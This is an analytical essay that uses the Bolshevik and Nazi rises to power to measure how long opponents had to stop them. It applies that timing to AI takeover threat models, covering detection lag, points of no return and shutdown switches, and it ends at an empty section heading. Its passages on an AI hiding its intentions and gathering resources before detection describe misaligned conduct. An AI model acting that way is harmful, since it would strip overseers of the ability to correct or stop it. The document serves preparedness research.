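# How long historical rises to great power took, and how much time opponents had to stop them

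## What counts as a rise, and how the time to stop it is measured

People who began with little money and no office have sometimes gained control of a country, a territory or a market. Vladimir Lenin led one faction of a small illegal party in 1903 and the government of Russia in 1917. Adolf Hitler joined a fringe party in Munich in 1919 and became chancellor of Germany in 1933. John D. Rockefeller invested in a Cleveland oil refinery in 1863, and within twenty years his company refined most of the oil in the United States. All three took more than a decade, and for much of that time somebody had the power to stop them.

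Researchers who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have a reason to study how people who began with little gained great power. They worry about an AI system that gathers money and computing power until nobody can switch it off. If people took years to gain great power, would an AI's opponents also have years to stop it?

An essay of January 2026 uses the Bolsheviks, Cortés, Bismarck and the East India Company as models of how a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, might take power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, made a more careful version of the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He examined three conquests by small Spanish and Portuguese forces and concluded that such a force can occasionally overrun large parts of the world with technology and diplomacy only somewhat better than its enemies'.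 He inferred that a takeover by a small AI is less far-fetched than many people think, though he granted that three cases prove nothing about AI. Kokotajlo was arguing about what is possible, but the same cases can also be used to measure how long a conquest took. Afonso de Albuquerque helped to plan the capture of the Indian Ocean's key ports in 1506 and had carried out the plan by 1513. Seven years is very quick for capturing an ocean's key ports, but it is long enough for an opponent to build ships.

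Other precedents seem to point to a much shorter time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. In both, an established order loses control quickly to an opponent with its own aims, and the loss is hard to prevent or reverse. If an AI hid its intentions as well as good conspirators do, there would be few signs to detect and little time to prepare. But the plotting is part of a coup, so a coup takes longer than the time between the first troop movements and the seizure of power. Comparing a coup with a revolution, or either with an AI takeover, requires using the same start and end points for each.

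### One time line

Six moments are enough to put very different rises on the same scale.

| Moment | What marks it |
|---|---|
| Founding | The movement, firm or bid for power begins |
| First signal | The earliest evidence from which an attentive opponent could have seen the threat |
| Recognition | Someone able to act understands the threat |
| Point of no return | Opponents can no longer stop the rise with the means they have |
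| Seizure | The riser takes office, a capital or a market |
| End of consolidation | No organised rival inside the country or market can reverse the result |

The rise is the time from founding to control of the state, territory or market. The detection lag runs from the first signal to recognition, and the response time runs from recognition to an action that takes effect. The opposition window is the time from the first signal to the point of no return.

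A first signal has to be something people could have noticed at the time, such as a published programme, a police report or a leaked secret contract. Without this rule, almost anything in a dictator's past could count, because it can look ominous in hindsight. The detection lag ends only when someone with the power to act, such as a minister, a general or a judge, recognises what is coming, even if a journalist recognised it earlier.

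Seizure and consolidation can be decades apart. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. That seizure took roughly an afternoon, but by Kokotajlo's account the Spanish then spent forty years ruling through puppets, putting down rebellions and fighting one another before their hold on the region was complete in 1572. The moments also need not come in the order of the table. If a riser who holds the capital could still lose a civil war, the point of no return comes after seizure. Recognition may come after the point of no return, or not at all.

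People who plan for AI emergencies divide the time in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts that definition and lists the steps of handling such an incident as detection, verification, response and recovery. The time officials spend checking whether an alarming report is true belongs to the detection lag, because they haven't understood the threat while they still suspect a false alarm. Even after they agree on the facts, they need time to decide what to do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI incident should trigger an emergency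 response. Without a threshold, officials use up part of the response time arguing about whether the incident is an emergency.

### Why it can be too late before anything has happened

For an opponent, the important date in a takeover is the day they can no longer do much to prevent it, not the day the new ruler moves in. Kokotajlo makes this point about AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He argues that the people trying to reduce the risk might lose the ability to reduce it much years before any AI gives orders to anyone. He was thinking partly of careers. Someone who trains for six years in order to help in year seven has wasted the effort if that ability was lost in year five, even if the world still looks normal in year ten.

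He gave three examples, and in none of them has an AI seized anything. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and other developers will soon build and release their own. There is no time to persuade them, so it would make no difference even if the conquest itself took years. The second has no single dangerous system. Many narrow AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing them down has become too strong, while safety research falls behind. The third needs only AI that is very good at persuasion. Public debate has become so tribal that nobody can get a government or laboratory to take the risk seriously anymore. The obstacle is a lack of technical knowledge in the first example, of political support in the second, and of the ability to think clearly together in the third.

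Kokotajlo found the same idea in the philosopher Toby Ord, who advised people to focus on the time when they can still do something about a catastrophe rather than the time when it strikes. Kokotajlo later gathered his historical posts into a sequence, *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, and recommended this post as one of the two to read for anyone who had time for only two.

When a rise passes the point of no return depends on the means its opponents have. A kitchen fire is past saving after a minute for a cook with a jug of water, but after perhaps half an hour for a fire brigade. Any date given for that point should therefore specify the opponents and their means, and opponents can move the date by preparing. Gruetzemacher bases his policy advice on this. He sorts AI incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and argues that measures installed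 beforehand, such as physical shutdown switches under human control, could move some incidents out of the impossible group. Such measures could delay the point of no return without slowing the AI. The point can also come sooner. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

The point of no return may also not fall on a single day. Kokotajlo allowed that influence over the future might be lost over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, and grades it on a five-level scale. At the top level, corrective measures no longer work. If the loss is gradual, the point of no return is better given as a range of months or years than as a date. The difference is small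 for a long rise, but for a short one the range may be as wide as the whole opposition window.

### The two formulas

Opponents cannot use the whole of the opposition window. Part of it goes by before they understand what they are looking at, and part while they get ready to act. What remains is the usable window:

**usable window = opposition window − detection lag − response time**

If the result is zero or less, opponents acting at their usual speed would have been too late to stop the rise. If it is large and the rise still succeeded, they failed for some reason other than lack of time.

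Research on AI uses the same subtraction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the term "control lag" for cases where important changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess them and respond. They add a caution that applies to any rise: a lag does no harm if existing restrictions already cover the change, or if deployment can wait. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a case in finance where AI agents may take an irreversible step at a random moment, at a rate that monitoring cannot influence. On that assumption, adding monitors cannot reduce the probability of catastrophe below a certain floor, because monitors can detect the step but not undo it. A compulsory delay before the step does lower the floor, but only as the delay grows past the expected detection time plus the reaction time.

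The opposition window itself depends on how fast the riser grows. Suppose that strength, however measured, doubles at regular intervals. Call the doubling time *D*, the size at the first signal *S*, and the size at the point of no return *P*. After a time *t* the riser's size is *S* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to *P* and solving for *t* gives the length of the window:

**opposition window = doubling time × log₂(size at the point of no return ÷ size at the first signal)**

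The base-2 logarithm counts how many doublings are left. For example, if an attentive opponent could notice a rise at 1% of the strength it needs, and nobody can stop it once it reaches 50%, it has to grow fiftyfold between those points, which takes log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings. In this example, opponents also need three months to understand the threat and six more to do something effective.

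| | Strength doubles every year | Strength doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition window | 5.6 years | 5.6 months |
| Detection lag and response time | 9 months | 9 months |
| Usable window | 4.9 years | none |

In the slow case the opponents have almost five years to spare, so they can fail, quarrel, lose an election and try again. In the fast case they recognise the threat after three months, when the riser has 8% of the strength it needs, which does not sound alarming. Their action takes effect in month nine, more than three months after the point of no return. The opponents are equally competent in both columns, and the signal comes equally early when measured in doublings.

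Earlier warning helps less when growth is fast. If the first signal comes at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, opponents gain 3.3 doublings, or more than three years in the slow case. In the fast case, this lengthens the opposition window to just under nine months, but opponents need nine, so they are still about a day late. With the signal at 1 percent, there is no usable window once the doubling time falls below about seven weeks. The only remedies then are to recognise and respond faster, to slow the growth, or to have put obstacles in place before the first signal.

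The second formula is an idealisation that fits human movements only roughly. A party may stall for years and then multiply its membership in a few months because a bank has failed or a war has gone badly. Membership is also not the same as power, so a rival's collapse can bring the point of no return nearer even if the rising group gains no recruits. The formula fits best where growth feeds on itself, as when a company reinvests its profits to make more profit or software copies itself. Writers on AI disagree about whether an AI would grow at a human movement's pace, a dispute known as slow versus fast takeoff.

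### Six cases, and the trouble with "could have"

The six cases sought power in different ways. The Bolsheviks used an armed insurrection and a civil war, and the Nazis used elections followed by an appointment. Hong Xiuquan, who founded the Taiping movement in China, turned a religious following into an army. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, made chemical weapons. Standard Oil bought its competitors or put pressure on them, and Cortés conquered with the help of local allies. If the timing looked similar across all six, it would be hard to attribute the similarity to one country or method. The signals can also be dated, because each case left some record in newspapers, letters or official files. Aum is the clear failure among them, and Cortés was very fast, taking about two years from landing to the fall of the Aztec capital. All six are famous because they got far, so they are a poor guide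 to how often such attempts fail early.

Historians can look up when a movement was founded and when it seized power. The point of no return is a matter of judgement, because saying that a government could still have stopped a movement in a given year is a claim about what would have happened if it had tried, which nobody can observe.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that professional observers of world politics were more likely to reject the idea that a known outcome had nearly gone the other way if they were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations. In experiments, many experts could surprise themselves when asked to think a particular what-if through. But the more effort they put into exploring alternative worlds, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many of them.

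Both habits would distort the dates. A historian who thinks the Russian monarchy was doomed anyway will put the Bolsheviks' point of no return early, which shortens the opposition window. One who has spent a long time imagining how a firmer minister might have behaved will put it late. To guard against this, historians can name the opponent, the action and the means, then check whether that action and those means were really available to that opponent at that date. Documents sometimes help. For example, historians can use German records from the 1930s to investigate when Britain and France could no longer have deterred Hitler from war, because the records show what he and his generals expected the two powers to do. Few opponents of rising powers had such evidence at the time, so a date that depends on it can mark the point of no return but not when opponents recognized the threat.

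## The Bolsheviks in Russia, 1903–1921

The Russian Social Democratic Labour Party, an illegal Marxist party with a few thousand members at most, split in two at its congress in the summer of 1903. Lenin's supporters called themselves Bolsheviks, from the Russian word for majority, and their more moderate rivals became the Mensheviks. Fourteen years later the Bolsheviks seized the Russian capital, Petrograd (now St Petersburg), and about three years after that they had beaten the last army capable of retaking it.

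Russia's calendar ran thirteen days behind the Western one until February 1918, which is why the October Revolution happened in November.

| Modern date (old style) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1903 | The party splits |
| 15 March 1917 (2 March) | The Tsar abdicates and a Provisional Government takes over |
| 16 April (3 April) | Lenin returns from exile |
| 16–20 July (3–7 July) | The July Days, a failed rising in Petrograd |
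| 10–13 September (28–31 August) | General Kornilov's march on Petrograd collapses |
| 13 and 18 September (31 August and 5 September) | Bolshevik resolutions win majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets |
| 7 November (25 October) | The Bolsheviks seize power |
| 19 January 1918 (6 January) | They close the elected Constituent Assembly after one sitting |
| November 1920 | The last large anti-Bolshevik army leaves Crimea |

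### Membership before and during 1917

The party's membership rose and fell in the years before it took power. Cliff, in *The Bolshevik Party Becomes a Mass Party*, puts the number of Bolsheviks at 13,000 in April 1906 and 46,143 in 1907, after the revolution of 1905 had weakened the Tsar's hold. Then the police recovered, and by 1910 the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks together probably had no more members than before 1905. Lenin claimed 30,000 to 50,000 Bolsheviks in August 1913, but even Cliff, a Marxist who admired him, thinks that was probably too high. The party later estimated that it had 23,600 members at the start of 1917, about half as many as in 1907.

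Nobody knows how many members the Bolshevik party had when it seized power. About a week before, Yakov Sverdlov, one of its chief organisers, told the Central Committee that there were 400,000, but he was arguing for an immediate uprising and had a reason to exaggerate. Four months later he gave a figure of 300,000, while insisting that the party had kept growing. Siegelbaum, in *Communist Party Building*, estimates 250,000 to 300,000. Newly published Soviet figures, reported to the U.S. State Department in 1947, put membership on the eve of the revolution at 240,000. Party statisticians in the 1920s found only 115,000 members in January 1918, possibly because they left out people who had signed up in the excitement and never came back.

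These figures imply very different doubling times, if growth began when the party became legal in March 1917.

| Estimate | Members | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlov, October 1917 | 400,000 | 2.0 months |
| Siegelbaum, at the seizure | 250,000–300,000 | 2.2–2.4 months |
| Official figure published in 1947 | 240,000 | 2.4 months |
| Party statisticians, January 1918 | 115,000 | 4.4 months |

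Even the slowest of these rates was much faster than the party's average growth before 1917. Membership did not quite double in the nearly eleven years between April 1906 and the fall of the Tsar. If the party had 2,000 members in 1903, which is a guess, its membership took almost four years to double, on average, up to 1917. The one exception was a burst in 1906–07, when membership doubled about every six or seven months. An attentive official could have learned from that burst that the party grew very fast whenever the state lost the ability to suppress it. The Bolsheviks took power fourteen years after their founding, but the outcome was decided in about the last eight months.

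### The Tsar's police

Tsarist officials easily detected the Bolsheviks. According to Cliff, at least one police agent attended every Bolshevik conference. One veteran estimated that at the start of the century a local Social Democratic group lasted three months on average before the police broke it up. Police arrests depleted the St Petersburg committee five times between January and July 1914, and three of its members that July were police agents.

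The best agent was Roman Malinovsky, a metalworkers' leader who joined the Moscow secret police's payroll in 1910. Badayev, in *The Bolsheviks in the Tsarist Duma*, describes how the police helped Malinovsky get into the Duma, the Russian parliament. He needed to keep his factory job to stand for election, so when a foreman was about to dismiss him, the police locked up the foreman until after the election. Malinovsky also sat on the Bolshevik Central Committee. In early 1913 he helped Sverdlov escape over a wall from a flat the police were watching, then telephoned the police with the address of Sverdlov's new hiding place. He betrayed Stalin at about the same time.

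So the authorities were quick to notice the Bolsheviks. In 1913 the director of the police department judged Lenin's faction the best organised in the underground and reported that the rest of the party was gathering around it. His department nevertheless wanted the party to stay divided. According to Spartacus Educational's *Roman Malinovsky*, the police chief Beletsky admitted ordering his agent to deepen the split. That presumably weakened the Social Democrats as a whole, but it also helped keep Lenin's organisation separate from people who might have moderated it.

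Lenin later argued that Malinovsky could ruin individuals but could not hold back the party's growth. He had an interest in saying so, because he had let Malinovsky, a police agent, onto the Central Committee, but the argument has some merit. Lenin was abroad for most of these years, out of the police's reach, and the Kennan Institute points out that whenever the police closed the party's legal cells, illegal ones could take over.

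The Tsar's police contained the Bolsheviks for fourteen years. By early 1917, after many arrests, the party was small, scattered and mostly unprepared for the revolution that overthrew the Tsar. That March, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison joined an uprising in the streets, and the monarchy and its police fell. The Bolsheviks had little to do with this. The Tsar's officials therefore had from 1903 to March 1917 to stop the party.

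### The July Days

The Provisional Government was supposed to govern until an elected Constituent Assembly could design a permanent political system. It had no reliable police and depended on the garrison of perhaps 215,000 to 300,000 men. But the soldiers looked first to the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' delegates that moderate socialists then controlled.

Lenin reached Petrograd on 16 April and the next day called for the soviets to take all power. This open programme for replacing the new government was its first warning sign. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch traces others from the following weeks in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*. Other parties had military branches, but only the Bolsheviks worked hard to win over the garrison, regiment by regiment and sometimes company by company. Their soldiers' newspaper soon had a circulation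 of 50,000. On 29 May the soviet at the Kronstadt naval base, near the capital, rejected the government's authority.

On 16 July the First Machine Gun Regiment, which had orders to send men to the front, started an armed rising. Lenin thought it premature because the provinces and the front would oppose it. The party's Central Committee agreed to lead it only late and reluctantly. For a time almost no soldiers in the capital would defend the government. Then news arrived that loyal troops were coming from the front, and ministers released documents meant to prove that Lenin was a German agent. Regiments that had stayed neutral sided with the government, and the rising failed.

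By 20 July at the latest, people with the power to act understood the threat. The government ordered Lenin's arrest, and he went into hiding. It jailed Leon Trotsky and many others and banned the soldiers' newspaper. On 24 July Alexander Kerensky, the new prime minister, approved a general's plan to break up the most rebellious regiments and remove 100,000 men from the garrison. He wrote on it that his officers must carry it out forcefully and "without deviation".

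They carried out only part of it. Commanders at the front did not want mutinous soldiers as reinforcements, so the transfers went slowly. A special commission gathered persuasive evidence of the Bolsheviks' part in the rising, but the government never published it and never brought any of the arrested Bolsheviks to trial. The leaders of the party's Military Organization, which ran its work among the troops, avoided arrest and began rebuilding. Their newspaper soon reappeared under another title. Meanwhile the government went on with the war, its summer offensive collapsed, and the soldiers' anger at the Bolsheviks faded. By early September the party had recovered much of what it had lost.

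### The Kornilov affair

In July Kerensky had made General Lavr Kornilov commander-in-chief, hoping to restore discipline. In September Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd. Historians still disagree about why. He may have meant to set up a dictatorship, or believed that the Bolsheviks had taken the capital or were about to. Kerensky had been negotiating with him, but decided that he was facing a coup and turned to the Soviet for help.

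The government also turned to the Bolsheviks for help against Kornilov. It released Bolshevik prisoners, including Trotsky, and authorised the issue of arms to the party's supporters in factories and barracks. Railway workers held up Kornilov's trains, and agitators talked his soldiers out of fighting. The march dissolved within four days without a battle, and the Bolsheviks kept the weapons.

Kerensky already knew what the Bolsheviks wanted, and had set out to break their hold on the garrison only seven weeks earlier. But he judged Kornilov the more urgent danger, and defending against him undid much of what remained of the July crackdown. Kerensky also lost support among both soldiers and officers. Ordinary soldiers knew that he had discussed harsher discipline with Kornilov and concluded that the two had plotted together. Many officers resented his arrest of Kornilov and other generals,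 and were unwilling to rescue him later.

The Bolsheviks had warned of a counter-revolution since before July, and now they appeared to have defeated one. Within days they won their first majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, and on 8 October Trotsky became chairman of the Petrograd soviet. Party cells spread in regiments that had helped put down the July rising.

### Kerensky's last three weeks

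On 18 October Kerensky tried again to get rid of the unruly regiments, ordering preparations to send them to the front and citing a German threat to Petrograd. When the order became public, the soldiers saw it as a second Kornilov plot, and the Soviet set up a Military Revolutionary Committee to examine how to defend the city. The Bolsheviks soon controlled this committee.

Kerensky had warning of the uprising. On 23 October the Bolshevik Central Committee voted ten to two to prepare one. Lev Kamenev, who had voted against, effectively revealed the plan in a newspaper on 31 October. The government still had time to arrest the organisers, but it had hardly any dependable troops. From 2 November the Military Revolutionary Committee replaced the government's representatives in the regiments with its own. When the district commander refused to let the committee approve his orders, almost the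 whole garrison agreed to ignore any order the committee had not signed. By 5 November the committee controlled the troops and the distribution of weapons.

Early the next morning, Kerensky's men raided and closed two Bolshevik newspapers, and in the afternoon he had most of the city's bridges raised. The committee's soldiers reopened the newspapers and seized the telephone exchange, the railway stations and the state bank, describing each step as defence of the Soviet. By the early hours of 8 November they had arrested the ministers in the Winter Palace.

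The timing of Kerensky's raid helped the Bolsheviks. In a lecture, Rabinowitch (2010) argued that Lenin's direct assault became feasible only after Kerensky had attacked and the committee had responded. Until then, most Bolshevik leaders had wanted to wait for a national Congress of Soviets, due to open on 7 November, and let it replace the government. The raid gave them a reason to fight that the soldiers would accept.

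### A coup or a mass movement?

How long opponents had to stop the Bolsheviks depends on what kind of event the October Revolution was. Rabinowitch grew up among Russian émigrés in the United States, and Kerensky sometimes came to dinner. They all agreed that a small band of fanatics had carried out a military coup with German money and little popular support. In *How the Bolsheviks Won* (Jacobin, 2017), Rabinowitch lists this among the usual Western explanations, along with the view that the Provisional Government was too soft on the radical left. If either explanation is right, a firmer crackdown in July 1917 might have destroyed the party.

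Rabinowitch's research led him away from the view he had grown up with. In the records of 1917 he found a party that was divided, open and quick to respond to opinion in factories and barracks. In mid-September, by the old calendar, Lenin demanded an immediate uprising, and his colleagues dismissed the demand. Rabinowitch is convinced that an attempt then would have brought a worse defeat than July's. Tetlock and Lebow warn about this kind of counterfactual judgement, but according to Stalin, Lenin himself later admitted that his colleagues had been right.

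At a meeting in Petrograd in late October, only eight of nineteen Bolshevik district representatives thought the masses were ready to fight. One organiser said that people in his district would come out if the Soviet asked them to, but few would if the party did. These reports from within the party fit neither a tight conspiracy nor a people eager to revolt. Most soldiers supported an end to the war and a government of the soviets, which they expected to include several socialist parties.

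Rabinowitch explains Kerensky's fall more convincingly than the coup reading does. The July arrests halted the Bolsheviks for some weeks but did nothing about the war, which kept producing new supporters for them. The government never completed the crackdown, so those who favour the coup reading can argue that July was a poor test. But a complete crackdown needed obedient regiments, and the lack of them was the problem it was meant to solve. The essay on the garrison does give the coup reading some support, since it grants that a few disciplined, well-armed units might have stopped the Bolsheviks even in November.

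The coup reading is stronger on the question of who ruled afterwards. Rabinowitch thinks the delegates arriving for the Congress of Soviets were almost certain to create a coalition of socialist parties. Lenin insisted on overthrowing the government before they could meet. The fighting drove the moderates out and left him with an all-Bolshevik cabinet. Capturing Lenin in July would probably not have saved Kerensky, but it could have prevented one-party rule.

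The two readings give different dates for when the Provisional Government could no longer stop the Bolsheviks with troops and arrests. If the October Revolution was a coup, the date is 5 November, when the government lost the garrison. Trotsky thought the outcome was at least three-quarters settled by then. If the Bolsheviks' strength was their popular following, a better date is 13 September, when Kornilov's failure had destroyed the soldiers' remaining loyalty to Kerensky.

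| | Coup reading | Mass-support reading |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | 17 April | 17 April |
| Recognition, at the latest | 20 July | 20 July |
| Point of no return | 5 November | 13 September |
| Opposition window | 202 days | 149 days |
| Time left after recognition | 108 days | 55 days |

The response time must be subtracted from the figures in the last row. Arrests took days, but clearing the garrison was still unfinished when Kornilov marched, 52 days after recognition. The usable window for clearing the garrison was therefore at most eight weeks on the coup reading and about three days on the other.

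A government willing to use political means had more time to stop the Bolsheviks. It could have sought peace or held the promised elections sooner. France elected a constituent assembly about two months after its revolution of February 1848. Russia's Provisional Government scheduled its elections for 25 November, more than eight months after the Tsar's abdication, and was overthrown before they took place.

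### The window that stayed open

The Bolsheviks let the elections to the Constituent Assembly go ahead and won about a quarter of the vote. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whose main support came from peasants, finished first. When the Assembly met in January 1918, it refused Bolshevik terms, and Lenin's government shut it down the next morning. The Socialist Revolutionaries' deep divisions had already made Lenin's task easier, as had their boycott of the soviets and other elected bodies after the seizure of power, which helped the Bolsheviks take over in provinces where they had little support.

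The Bolsheviks held the capital but were not yet safe. Kerensky's attempt to retake Petrograd with a small force failed within days, but by mid-1918 the country was in full civil war. Siegelbaum reports that desertions, deaths at the front and a purge had cut the party to no more than 150,000 members by August 1919. That autumn anti-Bolshevik armies, known as the Whites, came close to Petrograd and threatened Moscow. The title of Rabinowitch's 2026 book on Petrograd in 1919, *The Bolsheviks Survive*, fits their precarious position. He had argued in Berlin that the Bolsheviks took power with no plan for governing, and that even after a year the slide into dictatorship was still reversible.

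The Whites and their foreign allies probably lost their last chance to defeat the Bolsheviks between the failure of their offensives in late 1919 and the evacuation of Crimea in November 1920, long after the Bolsheviks had seized power. By March 1920 party membership had recovered to as many as 600,000. The Bolsheviks took a little over three years to consolidate power, and during that time their opponents had a real chance of winning, though only with a terrible loss of life. The July rising of 1917 had collapsed within days once a few regiments turned against it, with perhaps several hundred deaths. The civil war killed millions of people, mostly through hunger and disease, and the Bolsheviks were still in power when it ended.

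## Hitler and the Nazi Party in Germany, 1919–1934

Anton Drexler, a Munich toolmaker, founded the German Workers' Party on 5 January 1919. Adolf Hitler first came to a meeting that September, presumably on behalf of the city's military commandant, and soon joined. At the end of the year the party had 195 members. In February 1920 it adopted a programme and the name National Socialist German Workers' Party, or Nazi Party, and from July 1921 Hitler led it with dictatorial powers. The Nazis grew under the Weimar Republic, a democratic state that had police, courts and an army throughout, whereas the Bolsheviks had grown fastest after the Tsar's police ceased to exist.

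| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 1919 | Hitler attends his first party meeting |
| 8–9 November 1923 | An attempted coup in Munich fails |
| 27 February 1925 | Hitler refounds the party |
| 20 May 1928 | The party wins 2.6% of the national vote |
| 14 September 1930 | 18.3% |
| 31 July 1932 | About 37% |
| 6 November 1932 | About 33% |
| 30 January 1933 | President Paul von Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor |
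| 2 August 1934 | Hindenburg dies and Hitler takes over his powers |

### Members and votes

The party grew quickly twice, with a collapse in between. It had about 55,000 members in November 1923, when the authorities dissolved it, according to Hoser's *Nationalsozialistische Deutsche Arbeiterpartei*. The refounded party claimed just over 27,100 members at the end of 1925, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler*.

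| Period | Members | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1920 to November 1923 | 195 to 55,000 | 5.7 months |
| End of 1925 to 1928 or 1929 | 27,100 to 100,000 | 15–25 months |
| 1928 or 1929 to end of 1931 | 100,000 to 806,294 | 8–14 months |

The ranges come from a disagreement about when the party reached 100,000 members. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933* says it had done so by May 1928, while German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, gives that figure for 1929. After Hitler took office, people rushed to join the winning side. Falter's *Die „Märzgefallenen“ von 1933* (2013) found that these newcomers soon made up the majority of members, so membership must have at least doubled. If it had not shrunk during 1932, it passed 1.6 million. That means membership doubled roughly once a year between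 1929 and 1933, several times more slowly than the Bolsheviks' did in 1917.

The party's share of the vote rose sevenfold between May 1928 and September 1930, doubling every ten months. It took 22 months to double again, and in November 1932 the party lost two million votes. Its vote had stopped growing, well short of a majority, before Hitler became chancellor. Opponents could not have predicted when he would take office by extrapolating either trend.

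### Early bans, prison and a failed deportation

The first signal came on 24 February 1920, when Hitler presented the party's programme to a mass meeting in Munich. The Nazis wanted to deny citizenship to Jews and unite all Germans under a strong central state. Violence soon followed, and in January 1922 a court sentenced Hitler to three months in prison for his part in mistreating a political rival. He served about one month. On 15 November 1922 Prussia, which had about 60% of Germany's population, banned the party. It did so under the Law for the Protection of the Republic, which parliament had passed that summer after the murder of the foreign minister. So a government with the power to act had recognised the threat less than three years after the first signal. By autumn 1923 every other state had followed except Bavaria, where the party had its headquarters.

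On 8 November 1923 Hitler proclaimed a "national revolution" in a Munich beer hall, intending to march on Berlin much as Mussolini had marched on Rome a year earlier. The next day Bavarian police opened fire on his column. Four police officers and 14 Nazis died, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nazi Party*. Bavaria's state commissioner, Gustav von Kahr, dissolved the party that day and confiscated its assets.

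The ban on the Nazi Party lasted fifteen months. A Munich court sentenced Hitler to five years in a fortress on 1 April 1924, after a trial that he used as a platform and that made him famous. He left prison on 20 December, less than nine months later. A full term would have kept him there until late 1928 or spring 1929, so he would still have been free when the Great Depression reached Germany, but he would not have spent years rebuilding the party. Deportation might have hindered him more. Hitler was an Austrian citizen, and the Bavarian authorities planned to expel him, but Austria opposed it. He promised Bavaria's new minister-president that he would stay within the constitution, and Bavaria let him refound the party.

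Hitler's speech at the party's relaunch was so inflammatory that, ten days later, Bavaria banned him from speaking in public. Prussia, Saxony and several other states did the same. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, after poor Nazi results in state elections persuaded officials that he was no longer a danger. Prussia kept its ban until November 1928. The party itself was also illegal in Berlin from May 1927 to the end of March 1928, according to *The NSDAP in Germany*, a chronology by the Austrian research centre DÖW.

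The effect of silencing Hitler on his party's vote depends partly on whether his speeches won votes. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, recorded 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933. Using election results from about 1,000 counties, they compared changes in the Nazi vote in counties within ten kilometres of a speech with changes in unvisited counties that had been about equally likely to receive a visit. They judged that likelihood by the size of the electorate, earlier results, local party organisation and other factors. Most differences were within one percent of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any were statistically significant.

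The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. During the six-day campaign, Hitler flew around the country to make 21 appearances, while Hindenburg made none. IFLScience reported that Hitler gained one to two percentage points in the places he visited, but he lost the election by sixteen points.

These results make it unlikely that lifting the speaking bans caused the breakthrough of 1930, but they don't show that the bans were useless. Selb and Munzert compared places with one another, so they would have missed an effect that spread evenly across the country, though they think the fragmented press of the time makes such an effect improbable. Speeches also brought in money and recruits, and police reported a marked fall in attendance at Nazi meetings while the bans were in force.

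### What officials knew in 1930

The law that Prussia had used against the Nazis in 1922 expired in July 1929 because its supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to renew it. Parliament passed a weaker version the following March. In the meantime the party had begun to grow again, and officials were watching it. Maurer and Wengst's *Staat und NSDAP 1930–1932* (1977) publishes their files, and an introduction by the historian Gerhard Schulz traces what the authorities understood and when.

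On 22 January 1930 the army minister, Wilhelm Groener, issued a decree that equated the Nazis with the Communists. He wrote that both wanted to destroy the state by force and set up a party dictatorship. The next day the Nazi Wilhelm Frick became interior minister of the state of Thuringia, and he soon put party members in charge of the police in two cities. At the end of April officials from the interior ministries met in Berlin to discuss the party's unusually rapid growth. Most of them expected it to fade once the economy improved.

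A memorandum from the Prussian interior ministry, written in May, gave them reason to doubt that. *Memorandum of the Prussian Ministry of the Interior on Nazi Agitation* (1930), excerpted in German History in Documents and Images, describes a school for speakers, open since July 1929. Graduates who proved themselves received contracts for at least thirty speeches in eight months, at 20 Reichsmarks or more an evening plus expenses. In the larger towns, meetings of 1,000 to 5,000 people took place every day, and organisers often had to arrange a second one because the hall was full. The Prussian government had this detailed account of how the Nazis were winning support four months before the election that shocked the country.

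By the end of August two ministries had gone further and written legal cases against the party. Officials in the national interior ministry concluded that the Nazis were still trying to overthrow the republic by force, as in 1923, but with different tactics. Prussian officials wrote a longer treatise. Its title, as the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project records it, calls the party an association "Hostile to the State" and "Guilty of Treasonable Activity". The Prussian officials argued that the Nazis had kept their old aims, were still trying to undermine the army and police, and required every member to work actively for the cause. If so, the state could treat membership itself as participation in treason. Fifteen years later American prosecutors used the treatise as evidence against Frick at Nuremberg.

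In 1930 it had almost no effect. On 14 September the Nazis won 18.3% of the vote. Eleven days later Hitler swore before Germany's highest court that he would seek power only by legal means. The interior minister, Joseph Wirth, sent both memoranda to Groener and took the matter to the cabinet on 30 October. The chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, who had already held talks with Hitler, refused to regard the Nazis as equal in danger to the Communists. On 19 December the ministers agreed to make no decision against the party for the time being. The minutes do not mention the Prussian treatise, and the government did little to publicize such findings.

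In February 1931 the same high court ruled that at least parts of the party were working towards a violent overthrow and that later Nazi statements had superseded Hitler's oath. The ministers therefore could not say afterwards that the evidence had been too weak for a court. The ruling attracted less public attention than the oath had.

### Uniforms and stormtroopers

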